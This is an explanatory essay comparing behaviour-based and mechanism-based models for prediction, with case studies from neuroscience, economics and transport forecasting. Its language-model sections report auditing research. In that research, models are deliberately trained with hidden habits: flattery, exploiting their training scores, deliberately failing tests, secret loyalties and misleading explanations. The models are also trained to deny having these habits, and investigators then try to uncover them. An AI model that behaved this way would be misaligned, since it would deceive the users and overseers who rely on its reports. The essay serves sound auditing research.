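A neuroscientist might conclude that some of the 186 are "*Donkey Kong* transistors". Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". Each transistor helps with a small general operation, such as adding two numbers, and one game may need that operation at start-up when the others don't. The results therefore probably wouldn't apply to a fourth game. The researchers altered the system's parts directly, yet they got little more than a record of its behaviour, a list of which games fail after which damage.

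Damage can be more informative on a larger scale. In a 2014 parable, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that people have hit with hammers. She finds that all the ones with no picture have a damaged video card. She correctly concludes that the card is necessary, and someone could use this finding to repair the computers by replacing the card, but she still doesn't know how the card produces a picture.

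Jonas and Kording tried several other standard methods. With one, they found that some transistors switched at rates closely related to the brightness of the latest point on the screen, much as some neurons respond to particular sights. They knew from the design that none of the five examples they examined had a direct role in setting the brightness.

The researchers also used Granger causality, which tests whether the past activity of one region helps predict another region's activity. It correctly showed that the registers, which hold numbers temporarily, affect the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, but for *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory, but the researchers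 could recognise the matches only because they had a list of 25 known signals.

An engineer would explain the chip as a hierarchy, which none of the methods produced. The chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it. If the instruction is to add two numbers, the decoder activates a circuit that adds the contents of two registers. That circuit consists of smaller adders, which are made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors.

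The wiring map didn't give the researchers a model of the chip at a useful level of description either. A program that grouped transistors by their connections sorted them into several types, although the chip has only one physical type. The researchers could still use the map to simulate the games. Likewise, having all of a neural network's weights is enough to reproduce its behaviour but doesn't provide such a model.

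Jonas and Kording suggest that they would have learned more by controlling the program the chip ran. If the chip had repeated a single addition, the damage experiments could have shown which transistors take part in adding. Better theories would also have helped, they say, because somebody who knows that processors contain adders can look for one. The experiment therefore shows that several common methods failed on the start-up of three games, not that every possible experiment on the transistors would fail. They also caution against generalising from processors to brains, although they see little reason to think the same methods would work better on a brain.

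### Replies from neuroscientists

Michael Lewicki, a specialist in neural processing, told Communications of the ACM that the comparison was unfair in one respect, because a small group's failure to work out a chip's function doesn't mean that a whole field will fail to understand the brain after decades of developing special tools and theories. But he agreed with the main point, that researchers need data but can't rely on it alone. He compared neuroscience to astronomy before Newton, when astronomers had catalogued the planets' motions but didn't know what caused them.

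Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, describes an approach that Jonas and Kording didn't try. An investigator could vary the voltages on one transistor and record how it responds, do the same with a handful of transistors to identify logic gates, and then test adders and larger circuits in the same way. Combined with the wiring map, the results might give the account that engineers want. In effect, Benster proposes learning a system model by building behavioural models of the parts.

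He doubts that this would transfer easily to brains, because nobody knows whether a brain divides into modules as a chip does. He also discusses an experiment on young zebrafish, in which researchers recorded nearly all the neurons and then destroyed small groups that were active during swimming. The effects varied widely. The fish swam more often after damage to one area that researchers thought was important for swimming.

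Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, argue that part of the problem is damaging one element at a time. They evolved a small network to play *Space Invaders*. It scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play. Removing neuron 0 had little effect, but removing only that neuron's connection to itself lowered the score more than removing any other single connection did. Removing the whole neuron also removed its other connections, which evidently hid the effect.

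Their alternative is to damage many combinations of elements and calculate each element's Shapley value, a measure from game theory. Suppose a machine has two pumps, either of which can keep it running at its full output of 100. Removing either pump alone doesn't reduce output, so single removals suggest that neither matters. If somebody removes both, one after the other, the first removal reduces output by 0 and the second by 100. Each pump's contribution, averaged over the two possible orders, is 50, and the two contributions add up to the machine's full output.

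A network with N elements has 2^N combinations of damaged and intact elements, so Fakhar and Hilgetag estimated the values from 1,000 random orders. Neuron 0 now ranked as the most important neuron, which they traced mainly to its connection to itself. The method corrects an error in the single removals, but it still only ranks the elements. To find out what the important elements did, the researchers had to examine how the network worked. They found that its most critical connections were those through which two neurons inhibited themselves and each other.

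Other neuroscientists have proposed replacing the chip with artificial neural networks, which resemble brains more closely and allow the same complete access. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) acknowledges that researchers usually don't know how such a network solves its task, so they have no agreed answer to check the tools against. It suggests that trying the tools anyway could push researchers to define more explicitly what they mean by understanding.

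## Experiments that predict language models from the inside and from the outside

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to turn a neural network's weights and activations into a system model with few enough parts for people to reason about. If such a model is worth the effort, someone who has it should predict a language model's behaviour in new conditions better than someone who has seen only the outputs.

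### Predicting which answers are wrong

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked a language model questions in unfamiliar forms and tried to predict which of its answers were correct. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small chat model from Meta. They used five tasks, each with two unfamiliar versions.

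| Task | What the model had to do | Unfamiliar versions |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Read a sentence that repeats one of two names, and give the other | Chinese names; reworded question |
| Price tag | Say whether a price lies between two limits | Different currency sign; typing errors |
| Cities | Name the country a city is in | Labels in another language; examples all from one country |
| Exam | Answer multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | Options labelled Alfa, Bravo and so on; an extra option stating that the answer is A |
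| Harry Potter | Obey an instruction to pretend not to know the books | Longer passages; reworded question |

The changes left the correct answers the same, but the model made more mistakes. On the price task, its accuracy fell from 96% to 91% with the new currency sign and to 80% with typing errors.

The researchers compared three kinds of predictor. The first, a confidence score, uses the probabilities that the model gave to the words of its answer, which an investigator with grey-box access can often see. The researchers trained the second kind, activation probes, to tell right answers from wrong ones without asking what the activations do. The third kind uses only activations that play a known part in how the model solves the task. The most successful predictor of this kind was counterfactual simulation.

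Earlier research had found, for example, that a language model can solve the price task by checking whether an item's price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper limit. The answer is yes if both are true. Huang and colleagues looked for the activations that hold the result of each check by copying activations from one question into another and seeing whether the answer changed as it should if the model uses these checks. They found both results at the whole-number part of the price, the lower-limit result in layers 8 to 10 and the upper-limit result in layers 11 and 12.

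Suppose the model answers yes when asked whether an item priced at £7.50 costs between £5 and £10. If it did this by checking that the price is above the lower limit and below the upper limit, its activations should represent both checks as true. To test the first check, the researchers take a question that the model has already answered correctly and in which only the first check is false, such as whether a $2 item costs between $5 and $10. They rerun it with the activations for the first check replaced by those from the £7.50 question. If the copied activations represent "true", the answer should change from no to yes. They test the second check in the same way, with a $15 item. They repeat this with many other questions and score the £7.50 answer by the share of tests that give the expected result. They predict that answers with high scores are correct.

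Suppose the model also says yes for a £12 item with the same limits. If the unfamiliar sign disrupted the second check and the model reached yes some other way, copying the activations for that check into the $15 question won't change the answer to that question to yes. The score will be low, and the researchers will correctly predict a mistake. But if the model wrongly calculated that 12 is less than 10 and stored "true" in the usual place, the copied activations will produce the expected yes. The method can't detect this kind of mistake when the researchers take the expected result from the model's own answer.

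### How well the predictors did

Huang and colleagues measured success by AUC-ROC, the probability that the predictor gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect predictor gives 1. Across the ten unfamiliar versions, counterfactual simulation improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods, and it scored highest on eight of the ten. The table shows each task in its familiar form and in one unfamiliar form.

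| Task and version | Confidence score (best of four) | Activation probe at end of question | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, familiar | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.999 |
| Names, Chinese | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Price tag, familiar | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.907 |
| Price tag, new currency sign | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Cities, familiar | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.908 |
| Cities, examples from Suriname | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
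| Exam, familiar | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.785 |
| Exam, misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, familiar | 0.682 | 0.940 | 0.919 |
| Harry Potter, reworded | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

On familiar questions, knowing the mechanism often gave no advantage. The activation probe did better on prices and Harry Potter, and the confidence score did slightly better on the exam. Huang and colleagues attribute the exam result to how little anyone knows about the mechanism. The exam covers subjects from abstract algebra to international law, but their account describes only how the model picks one option from a list.

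In the city task, the simulation's advantage over the confidence score grew as conditions became less familiar. Each question came with two worked examples, both from the same country. With examples from Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and the AUC-ROC was 0.933 for the confidence score and 0.932 for the simulation. With examples from Suriname, the model was right 72% of the time, and the confidence score's AUC-ROC fell to 0.739 while the simulation's was 0.931.

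Activation probes also did better when the researchers placed them on the activations that hold the key step. On Chinese names, such a probe scored 0.806, compared with 0.607 for one at the end of the question. Many activations differed between right and wrong answers on familiar questions, but few still did after a change, and most of those helped produce the answer. This fits the causal argument about records and interventions, since a feature that merely accompanies correct answers may stop doing so when conditions change.

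The experiment is good evidence that internal knowledge can help after a distribution shift, though the help is limited. The researchers had to run the model on each new question before they could make a prediction, and they predicted only whether the answer was right. This is useful for deciding whether to rely on an answer, but not for knowing in advance what a model will do with questions nobody has asked. The researchers also chose changes that leave the right way of solving the task the same, so the two-check account still applied. The simulation needs a lot of computing power because each prediction requires many runs, and the researchers didn't have enough to try it on a model with 70 billion parameters.

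### Looking for a planted habit

Finding a hidden habit in a model is harder than checking its answers against known ones, because the tester doesn't know what to look for. Researchers study this problem with auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a secret habit or objective and another group tries to discover it.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game with a model trained to exploit the scoring system used in its training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human auditors found the objective. Anthropic later reproduced the model with Meta's larger Llama 3.3 70B. Simple black-box methods failed to find the objective in this version, although an internal feature related to reinforcement learning, which uses such scores to train models, was active. Jordan Taylor and colleagues ran a different game, in which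 black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

People can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. They planted 14 habits in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattering every user, giving only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic, and favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. For each habit, they trained some copies on conversations that showed it and others on documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train each copy not to admit its habit, which made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

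Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 set-ups. The investigator could chat with the model in all of them and use one additional tool in most. It made 16 attempts at each model in every set-up. Each attempt ended with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. With chat alone, 35.5% of attempts succeeded.

The three best tools were all black-box. In each, a second AI model wrote a varied batch of 20 or 100 prompts, and the investigator read all the results. One tool gave the model under investigation plain text to continue outside a conversation, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. Another had that model write the user's side of a conversation (53.2%). The third, called prefilling, supplied the first words of the model's reply and let it continue (51.6%). None of these techniques did better than ordinary chat when the investigator had to write its own prompts one at a time. Much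 of the gain therefore came from using many different prompts.

Of the five tools that used internal access, some described the model's activations to the investigator, and others steered the model by adding a fixed pattern to them. On models trained on documents and given the milder training against admissions, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. The tool that gave the model text to continue reached 86.6% on the same models. With the stronger training against admissions, the internal tools lowered the success rate by an average of 3.5 points for models trained on documents and 3.8 points for those trained on conversations. Steering towards honesty lowered the overall rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

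Results were mixed for individual habits. One group of models became sceptical when conversations turned to specific laws on AI. On one of these models, the investigator succeeded once in 16 attempts with chat alone, eight times with features found by a sparse autoencoder (a method of splitting activations into simpler pieces), 14 times with another AI model that described the activations in words, and 15 times with each of two black-box tools. No internal tool helped to find the favouritism towards Anthropic staff, but when the investigator had the model write users' messages, it succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another. The invented users tended to work at Anthropic, so the investigator knew what to ask about next.

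Black-box tools didn't always work either. The hardest group was trained on conversations and received the stronger training against admissions. On that group, nine of the 12 additional tools did worse than chat alone, and none added more than 2.1 points.

### What the audits measure

AuditBench's results do not show that activations contain less information than outputs. The best-performing black-box tools could try a hundred prompts tailored to the investigator's current suspicion, while the tools that read activations used the same 50 general prompts every time. The investigator also failed to use some of the information it received. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing answers that worked only for the test cases. When investigating this model, the investigator received sparse autoencoder features about the input and output formats of competitive programming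 problems, but it kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

A better internal tool can change the ranking. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tried a new form of steering towards honesty on AuditBench's document-trained models. The success rate was about 83% to 91%, compared with 42% to 44% without steering. That is about as good as the best black-box tool in the original study, though document-trained models are the easier ones to audit.

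The planted habits also vary in strength. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against an unaltered copy of a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. Only seven showed their habit on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than the unaltered copy did, which were the requirements for passing. An investigator may therefore miss a habit because the model rarely shows it, not because the tool is bad.

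Other audits have produced results similar to AuditBench's. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to use a piece of information while denying they had it. In one family, the models gave advice suited to a woman but said they didn't know the user's gender. Black-box methods, especially prefilling, worked best in every setting. Internal methods helped consistently, but less. However, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports a planted loyalty that black-box audits missed, and suggests trying internal methods on it.

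Black-box access in these studies is broader than what an ordinary user has. Many public chatbots don't let people write the opening of the model's reply or have the model write the user's next message. An outside auditor who can only type questions may be closer to AuditBench's 35.5% than to its 58.0%.

### When a model's explanations mislead

Internal access is less valuable when a model explains itself truthfully, because an investigator who uses an internal tool to find the rule behind the model's decisions might have learned it just by asking. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) therefore trained models to give truthful explanations, misleading explanations or none.

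The researchers trained 720 copies of a small model, Gemma-2-2B, to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. In one scenario, the model reads ten facts about its situation and decides whether to break a safety policy. The rule might be to answer yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. A model that explains itself truthfully would cite those three facts. A model that gives misleading explanations might follow the same rule but cite the user's lack of authorisation, the complexity of the request and the user's low trust score.

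A predictor saw ten of the model's decisions and then predicted its decisions on 90 other inputs. In most set-ups, the predictor also received one other source of information, and an AI model worked out the rule. The table gives the percentage of decisions predicted correctly.

| Information | No explanation | Truthful explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
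| Decisions and the model's explanations | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Decisions and relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Decisions and sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Decisions and circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Decisions, assuming a decision tree | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Asking the model worked at least as well as any internal method when its explanations were truthful, but worse than using the ten decisions alone when they were misleading. In the misleading case, relevance patching, which uses the network's internals to estimate how much each fact contributed to the decision, helped by about four points. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit, and neither did circuit tracing, which is meant to follow the computation from one internal feature to the next.

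Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much an internal reading can help. If I is the information that the reading provides about a new decision, beyond what the recorded decisions, the explanation and the new input already provide, then the best possible accuracy can rise by at most

√(I / 2),

with I measured in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms. If I is 0.005, for example, the gain is at most five percentage points. If it is zero, internal access is useless for this prediction, however much it tells an investigator about other matters.

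The last row of the table comes from a program that had no internal access but knew that the hidden rule was a decision tree, a series of tests on individual facts. The program listed trees that fitted the ten decisions and predicted by a vote among them. With misleading explanations it scored 78.5%, almost the same as the best internal method. As with the machine known to have at most three states, one correct assumption about the inside made the record much more useful, but an auditor of an ordinary chatbot doesn't know what form its rules take.

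In the two settings without truthful explanations, relevance patching's lead over the recorded decisions alone also shrank as the number of decisions rose from three towards 50. With three decisions, the lead was about ten points. But the planted rules were balanced so that each model's answer was yes between 40% and 60% of the time. This made almost every decision informative, which isn't the case for rare behaviour.

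Zhong and colleagues also explain why most internal methods failed. They tested whether each method's readings showed which facts the rule depended on. Relevance patching and a similar method performed well on this test (AUC above 0.79), but sparse autoencoders did no better than chance. Several of the weaker methods mainly picked up which facts were in the input, whether or not the model used them. This agrees with Huang's results, in which the useful activations were those that helped produce the answer.

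### Several explanations for one network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether internal access settles which model of the system is right. The networks it used were trained on simple logical functions and were small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation.

One such function is "exactly one of A and B is true". A network could work out whether at least one is true and whether both are, then combine the results. It could instead work out whether only A is true and whether only B is true, then combine those. Both methods give the same output for every input.

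Méloux and colleagues found that examining a network's internals didn't give a unique explanation of its behaviour by the field's usual standards. Different subsets of the network's parts could reproduce its behaviour, and the same subset could have more than one interpretation. Several algorithms could pass tests in which researchers alter activations and compare the effects with each algorithm's predictions. A single algorithm could also match different sets of activations in the same network.

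This weakens the case for system models in one way, because an investigator who finds an explanation that passes these tests can't assume it is the only one. But this uncertainty matters mainly for repair and redesign. Checking all four possible inputs is enough to predict the outputs of a network that computes "exactly one of A and B is true".

Huang's counterfactual simulation relies on the same kind of test, so another account of the price task might have passed it too. If two sets of activations match a proposed step equally well, the researchers suggest choosing the set that better predicts which answers are correct. An explanation can help with prediction even if it isn't unique.

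### Sparse autoencoders and activation probes

Sparse autoencoders are one of the main methods for finding a network's parts. They rewrite each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a very long list, in the hope that each feature corresponds to one idea. Such features ought to keep their meaning in new conditions, whereas an ordinary activation probe might rely on coincidences in its training examples.

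*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested this on eight datasets with a distribution shift. The researchers trained both kinds of classifier on ordinary examples and tested them on altered ones, such as text in another language or questions about cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Classifiers based on the autoencoder's apparently meaningful features generally did worse than logistic regression, a simple statistical method, applied directly to the activations.

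*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) found that linear activation probes and sparse autoencoders both failed on new combinations of familiar concepts. A network can represent more concepts than it has numbers to store them in, so the concepts overlap. A straight dividing line may then separate the training examples but not a combination that never appeared among them. The paper reports success with sparse coding, which searches separately for each input to find a small set of concepts that would produce its activations. The autoencoders may therefore have failed because of how they find features, rather than because the idea of dividing activations into parts is wrong.

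### From narrow tasks to whole models

Huang and colleagues predicted mistakes on questions with a fixed form, and the auditors looked for one planted habit at a time. Nobody has an account of a whole language model's mechanisms, so none of these experiments could use one to predict how a model would behave across ordinary use. Huang and colleagues argue that partial knowledge can be enough and give the exam as an example, but that knowledge helped least on the exam. The simulation was slightly worse than the confidence score on familiar questions and only 0.04 better with the misleading option.

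Planted habits may also differ from those that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model for one narrow purpose changes a small part of its activations in easily read ways, so internal methods may work better on their models than on others. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones. Cywiński and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by mixing in ten times as much unrelated training data for two of their three families.

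Whether an audit finds a planted behavior can depend as much on how the behavior was planted as on how the auditors search. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) concludes that the training method strongly affects how easily researchers can interpret models with planted behaviors. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), researchers planted biases in models that answer medical questions. Black-box audits succeeded more often on models that stated the bias more frequently in their text, with a correlation of 0.79.

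Zhong and colleagues argue that failures on planted rules are still informative, because methods that struggle in such a simple setting are unlikely to solve a harder one. That seems right for an auditor using today's tools on a newly altered model, but it is less certain for sparse autoencoders in general. Both *Pando* and AuditBench used autoencoders made for the model before it was altered. These may have had no feature for a rule that the model learned later, but they could still have features for habits it already had.

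## Economic forecasts after a change of policy

Economists have been fitting models to behaviour, and then seeing conditions change, for much longer than AI researchers have. Their best-known case began in 1958, when A. W. Phillips compared unemployment and wage growth in Britain from 1861 to 1957 and found that wages usually rose faster when unemployment was low. Others found a similar relation between unemployment and price inflation. By the 1960s many economists took this "Phillips curve" to mean that a government could choose lower unemployment if it accepted higher inflation.

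In the late 1960s Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman argued that this trade-off would disappear once people expected the higher inflation. They reasoned from the decisions of individual firms and workers. A firm that can sell its product for more than it expected may think demand for it has grown, and hire more people. If the firm expected all prices to rise, including its own costs, it has no reason to hire.

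A simple equation captures the idea, with every quantity in per cent:

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

Suppose inflation has varied around 2% for decades and people always expect 2%. An analyst who doesn't account for expectations will find that unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation fits the record perfectly. The government then raises inflation to 4% and keeps it there for some years.

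| Situation | Inflation | Expected inflation | Actual unemployment | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| First year of the new policy | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| People now expect 4% | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Government goes back to 2% | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 |

The fitted curve is right in the first year of the new policy, when the government is most likely to check it. To hold unemployment at 4% after that, the government would have to keep inflation two percentage points higher than people expect. If people expect inflation to match last year's, inflation would have to be 4%, then 6%, then 8%, and so on.

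### Lucas's critique

Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that a change of policy will change the equations in the large statistical models that governments used at the time. These equations summarise how people decide what to buy, produce and invest in, and good decisions depend on what people expect to happen, including what they expect the government to do.

A more careful analyst might try to save the Phillips curve by adding last year's inflation to it. Suppose inflation has tended to drift back towards 2% after a shock, so that people sensibly expect 1% plus half of last year's figure. The analyst will then find that

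unemployment = 5.5 − 0.5 × inflation + 0.25 × last year's inflation.

This again fits perfectly, and it gives unemployment of 4.5% if inflation stays at 4% forever. The true answer is 5%, because people who live with a steady 4% will stop expecting it to drift back. Economists had used calculations of this kind to test Phelps and Friedman's claim, and according to Lucas, the tests rejected it in all the major models. He showed that these tests would have rejected the claim even if it were true.

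The number 0.5 isn't safe either. In Lucas's own model, sellers see the price of their product but can't tell how much of a rise is due to general inflation. They respond to a surprise in proportion to

v / (v + s),

where v is the variance of individual prices relative to the average and s is the variance of the general price level around what people expected. If the two are equal, the fraction is one half. If a new policy makes the general price level more erratic and s becomes three times v, the fraction falls to a quarter, and the same surprise has half the effect on output. Somebody who had the equation with expected inflation in it, and so had a system model of a sort, would still go wrong if they treated its 0.5 as fixed.

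Lucas gave another example, from household spending. Suppose a household spends 90% of the income it expects to last. Because its income has been irregular, it at first treats only 40% of any change as lasting, and treats more of it as lasting if the change continues. The government then announces a permanent payment of £100 a year. A rule fitted to the household's past predicts £36 of extra spending in the first year and about £58 in the second, but a household that understands the announcement spends an extra £90 a year from the start. Lucas pointed out that the rule would have worked well before the announcement whether an economist had derived it from theory or found it by trial and error, so its earlier success doesn't show whether it will still work afterwards.

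These errors can be large. In 1967 Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated how much tax credits increase business investment, assuming that firms expect any tax change to be permanent. But firms that expect a credit to end soon have a reason to bring purchases forward. Lucas calculated that if a credit is usually absent for five years and then available for one, its effect could be about 4.5 times as large as Hall and Jorgenson's method implied. He thought the figure would be somewhat lower in a model with realistic delays.

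### What the critique leaves alone

Lucas praised the models' record at forecasting the next few months. Forecasters achieved it partly by ignoring their own theory. They rarely used data from before 1947, they often re-estimated their equations, and if a model's predictions had been too high for several quarters, they lowered them by the average error. This kind of feedback works like a thermostat, without anybody knowing the cause of the error. It doesn't help a government that has to choose between two policies before trying either.

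Lucas accepted that economists who model individual decisions can predict the response to a new policy only if people understand the policy and the economists know how people understand it. He thought neither kind of model would give reliable forecasts when a government improvises or deliberately misleads the public. Even the effects of the tax credit that Congress introduced in 1962 were hard to predict, because the credit was new and nobody could be sure what firms expected to happen to it.

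Lucas and Thomas Sargent recommended comparing policy rules as if each would last. Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon objected that this method is open to the same critique, as Herschel Grossman reports in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*. If governments sometimes change their rules, sensible people will allow for that, and their behaviour under the present rule will depend on which rule they think may come next.

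### The 1970s

In 1969 the United States had unemployment of 3.5% and consumer price inflation of about 5.5%. By 1975 unemployment was 8.5% and inflation about 9%. Unemployment and inflation cannot both rise along a stable Phillips curve. Lucas wrote that the fitted curves had roughly forecast the first phase of the inflation but not the shift that followed, which is the pattern in the table above. *Gears vs Behavior* uses the episode as its main real-world example of a behavioural model that failed when the central bank, which was part of the system, began to act differently.

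Phelps and Friedman correctly predicted that the curve would shift. But their theory implies only that steady inflation stops lowering unemployment. For unemployment to rise far above its usual level, inflation has to be well below what people expect, or there has to be another cause. With the made-up numbers in the simple equation, unemployment of 8.5% and inflation of 9% would occur together only if people had expected inflation of 16%. The rise in the price of oil, which roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, was one such other cause. Many Keynesian economists, who had built the models that Lucas criticised, tested for the effects of changes in policy and generally concluded that other factors were the main causes of the decade's troubles.

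The equation shows why this is hard to settle. Suppose inflation is 4% and the fitted curve forecasts 4% unemployment, but the actual figure is 5%. Two different explanations each give exactly 5%. People may have come to expect 4% inflation, as Phelps and Friedman said they would, or they may still expect 2%, while more expensive oil has raised the first number in the equation from 5 to 6.

But the two accounts have different policy implications. If the first is right, a return to 2% inflation will raise unemployment only until people's expectations adjust, and unemployment will then return to 5%. If the second is right, unemployment will be 6% for as long as the effect of the oil price lasts. Either way, a government that brought inflation back to 2% would see 6% unemployment in the first year. Asking people what inflation they expect could distinguish the two accounts. More years of unemployment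 and inflation figures could also help, but only if nothing else changed during those years. A great deal changed in the 1970s, and nobody could rerun the decade with cheap oil or a different central bank.

### Looking for the instability directly

Other economists tested whether particular equations, such as those for spending or the demand for money, had shifted when policy did, and many found little sign of a shift. This is evidence that the effect Lucas described is often small, at least for the modest policy changes that make up most of the record. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because in 2001 Jesper Lindé simulated an economy in which people did adjust to policy and found that a standard test usually couldn't detect the adjustment in records of realistic length.

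Models built from individual decisions haven't always been more stable than equations based only on the past. Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer compared the two kinds across changes in American monetary policy and found that some of the models in which people look ahead were less stable. In 2007 Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Juan Rubio-Ramírez estimated a detailed model of the American economy and let its supposedly fixed parameters vary over time. The parameters that describe how firms set prices moved with inflation. A firm has more reason to change its prices when inflation is high, so the model had treated as constant something that firms decide.

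Lucas noted that equations can drift for reasons unrelated to policy, such as new technology, which a model of how people respond to the government won't predict.

### Forecasting passengers on a new railway

Models of individual choice have had their clearest successes on narrower questions. In the early 1970s San Francisco was building an electric railway, Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), and planners wanted to know how many people would commute on it. McFadden (2002) recalls in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* that the usual tool was the gravity model. It divided a city into zones and predicted the traffic between two zones from their sizes and the travel time between them, much as one calculates the gravitational pull between two planets. It could not represent well a kind of transport that didn't exist yet.

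Daniel McFadden modelled individual travellers instead. Each way of getting to work has a score, V, which depends on features such as its cost, the travelling time and the walk at either end. The probability that a traveller chooses option i is

e^Vᵢ / (e^V₁ + e^V₂ + e^V₃ + …).

If a car scores 1 and a bus scores 0 for a certain group, the formula predicts that 73% will drive and 27% will take the bus. If a train that scores −1 is added, the prediction becomes 66.5% for the car, 24.5% for the bus and 9% for the train. The train's score can be calculated before anyone has ridden it, because it depends on cost and travelling time, and people's existing choices show how much they care about those.

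McFadden's team surveyed travellers before the railway was running and interviewed the same people again in 1975.

| Way of travelling to work | Forecast (%) | Actual (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 55.8 | 59.9 |
| Sharing a car | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| Bus | 14.9 | 12.2 |
| BART | 6.3 | 6.2 |

The official forecast for BART had been about 15%. Such errors were common. According to *Scaling the Summit* in Transfers Magazine, Don Pickrell found in 1989 that forecasts for ten federally funded American rail projects exceeded actual ridership by an average of 65%.

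The BART figure makes the model look somewhat better than it was. The forecast for driving alone was wrong by four percentage points, and McFadden says his team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons". They had overestimated how far people would walk to public transport and how many would use the bus once the railway opened. The formula also assumes that a new option takes the same fraction of travellers from every existing one, whereas a train might attract mostly bus passengers. The comparison with the official forecast isn't a clean test of method either, since McFadden says both the gravity model and enthusiasm for the project had influenced that forecast.

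It is also debatable how far this was a model of how the system works. The team divided a city's traffic into individual travellers, which the gravity model didn't do, but they treated each traveller as a black box and modelled only behaviour, by fitting the scores to travellers' choices.

### Predicting the effect of a school subsidy

In 1997 the Mexican government began PROGRESA, a programme that paid poor rural families if their children attended school regularly. It randomly assigned 320 villages to receive payments and 186 to serve as a control group. Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, used this experiment to test a model fitted without data from families receiving the subsidy. They published the final version in 2006.

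School had been free, so no family's past behaviour showed directly how it would respond to a change in the price. But children aged 12 to 15 could earn wages, which they gave up by going to school. Todd and Wolpin (2023), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, use a welfare payment to explain an idea that also applies to a school subsidy. Suppose a family has an income of 1,000 pesos, its child could earn 300, and the government offers 100 for attending school. The family will have 1,100 if the child attends and 1,300 if the child works. A family with an income of 1,100 and a child who could earn 200 faces the same choice without a subsidy. If the record contains enough families of the second kind, and the two kinds are otherwise alike, their behaviour shows what the first kind will do.

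If we assume that families care about the money they end up with and whether their child is in school, a model can treat an untried policy as a situation people have already faced.

In the full model, parents decided every year whether to have another child and whether each existing child would study, work or stay at home, taking the future into account. Todd and Wolpin fitted it to data from the control group and from the subsidised villages before payments began, then forecast school attendance in the subsidised villages in 1998.

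| Children aged 12 to 15 | Forecast attendance (%) | Actual attendance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Girls | 74.9 | 74.4 |
| Boys | 77.1 | 76.3 |

Most of the children would have attended without the subsidy, so these figures are less impressive than they seem. Predicting how much the subsidy changes attendance is harder. For girls in the subsidised villages, Todd and Wolpin predicted a rise of 10.1 percentage points, and different analyses of the experiment gave rises of 7.9 to 10.3. They predicted a similar rise for boys, but the measured effect was smaller and usually too small to distinguish from zero. The model also tended to underestimate attendance without the subsidy by a few points, so the close match for boys' attendance with the subsidy probably owes something to two offsetting errors. Among children who had finished primary school but were behind for their age, the forecasts of attendance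 were too high by 7.2 points for girls and 8.4 for boys.

Todd and Wolpin also used the model to predict the effects of subsidies that nobody had tried. Almost all children already attended the early grades, so the payments there changed little. The model predicts that if the government stopped paying for grades 3 to 5 and used the money to pay more for later grades, the programme would add about 25% more schooling at the same cost. The experiment can't confirm this, because every eligible family received the same schedule of payments. Anyone who accepts the prediction is trusting the model on a new schedule because it succeeded on the one that was tested.

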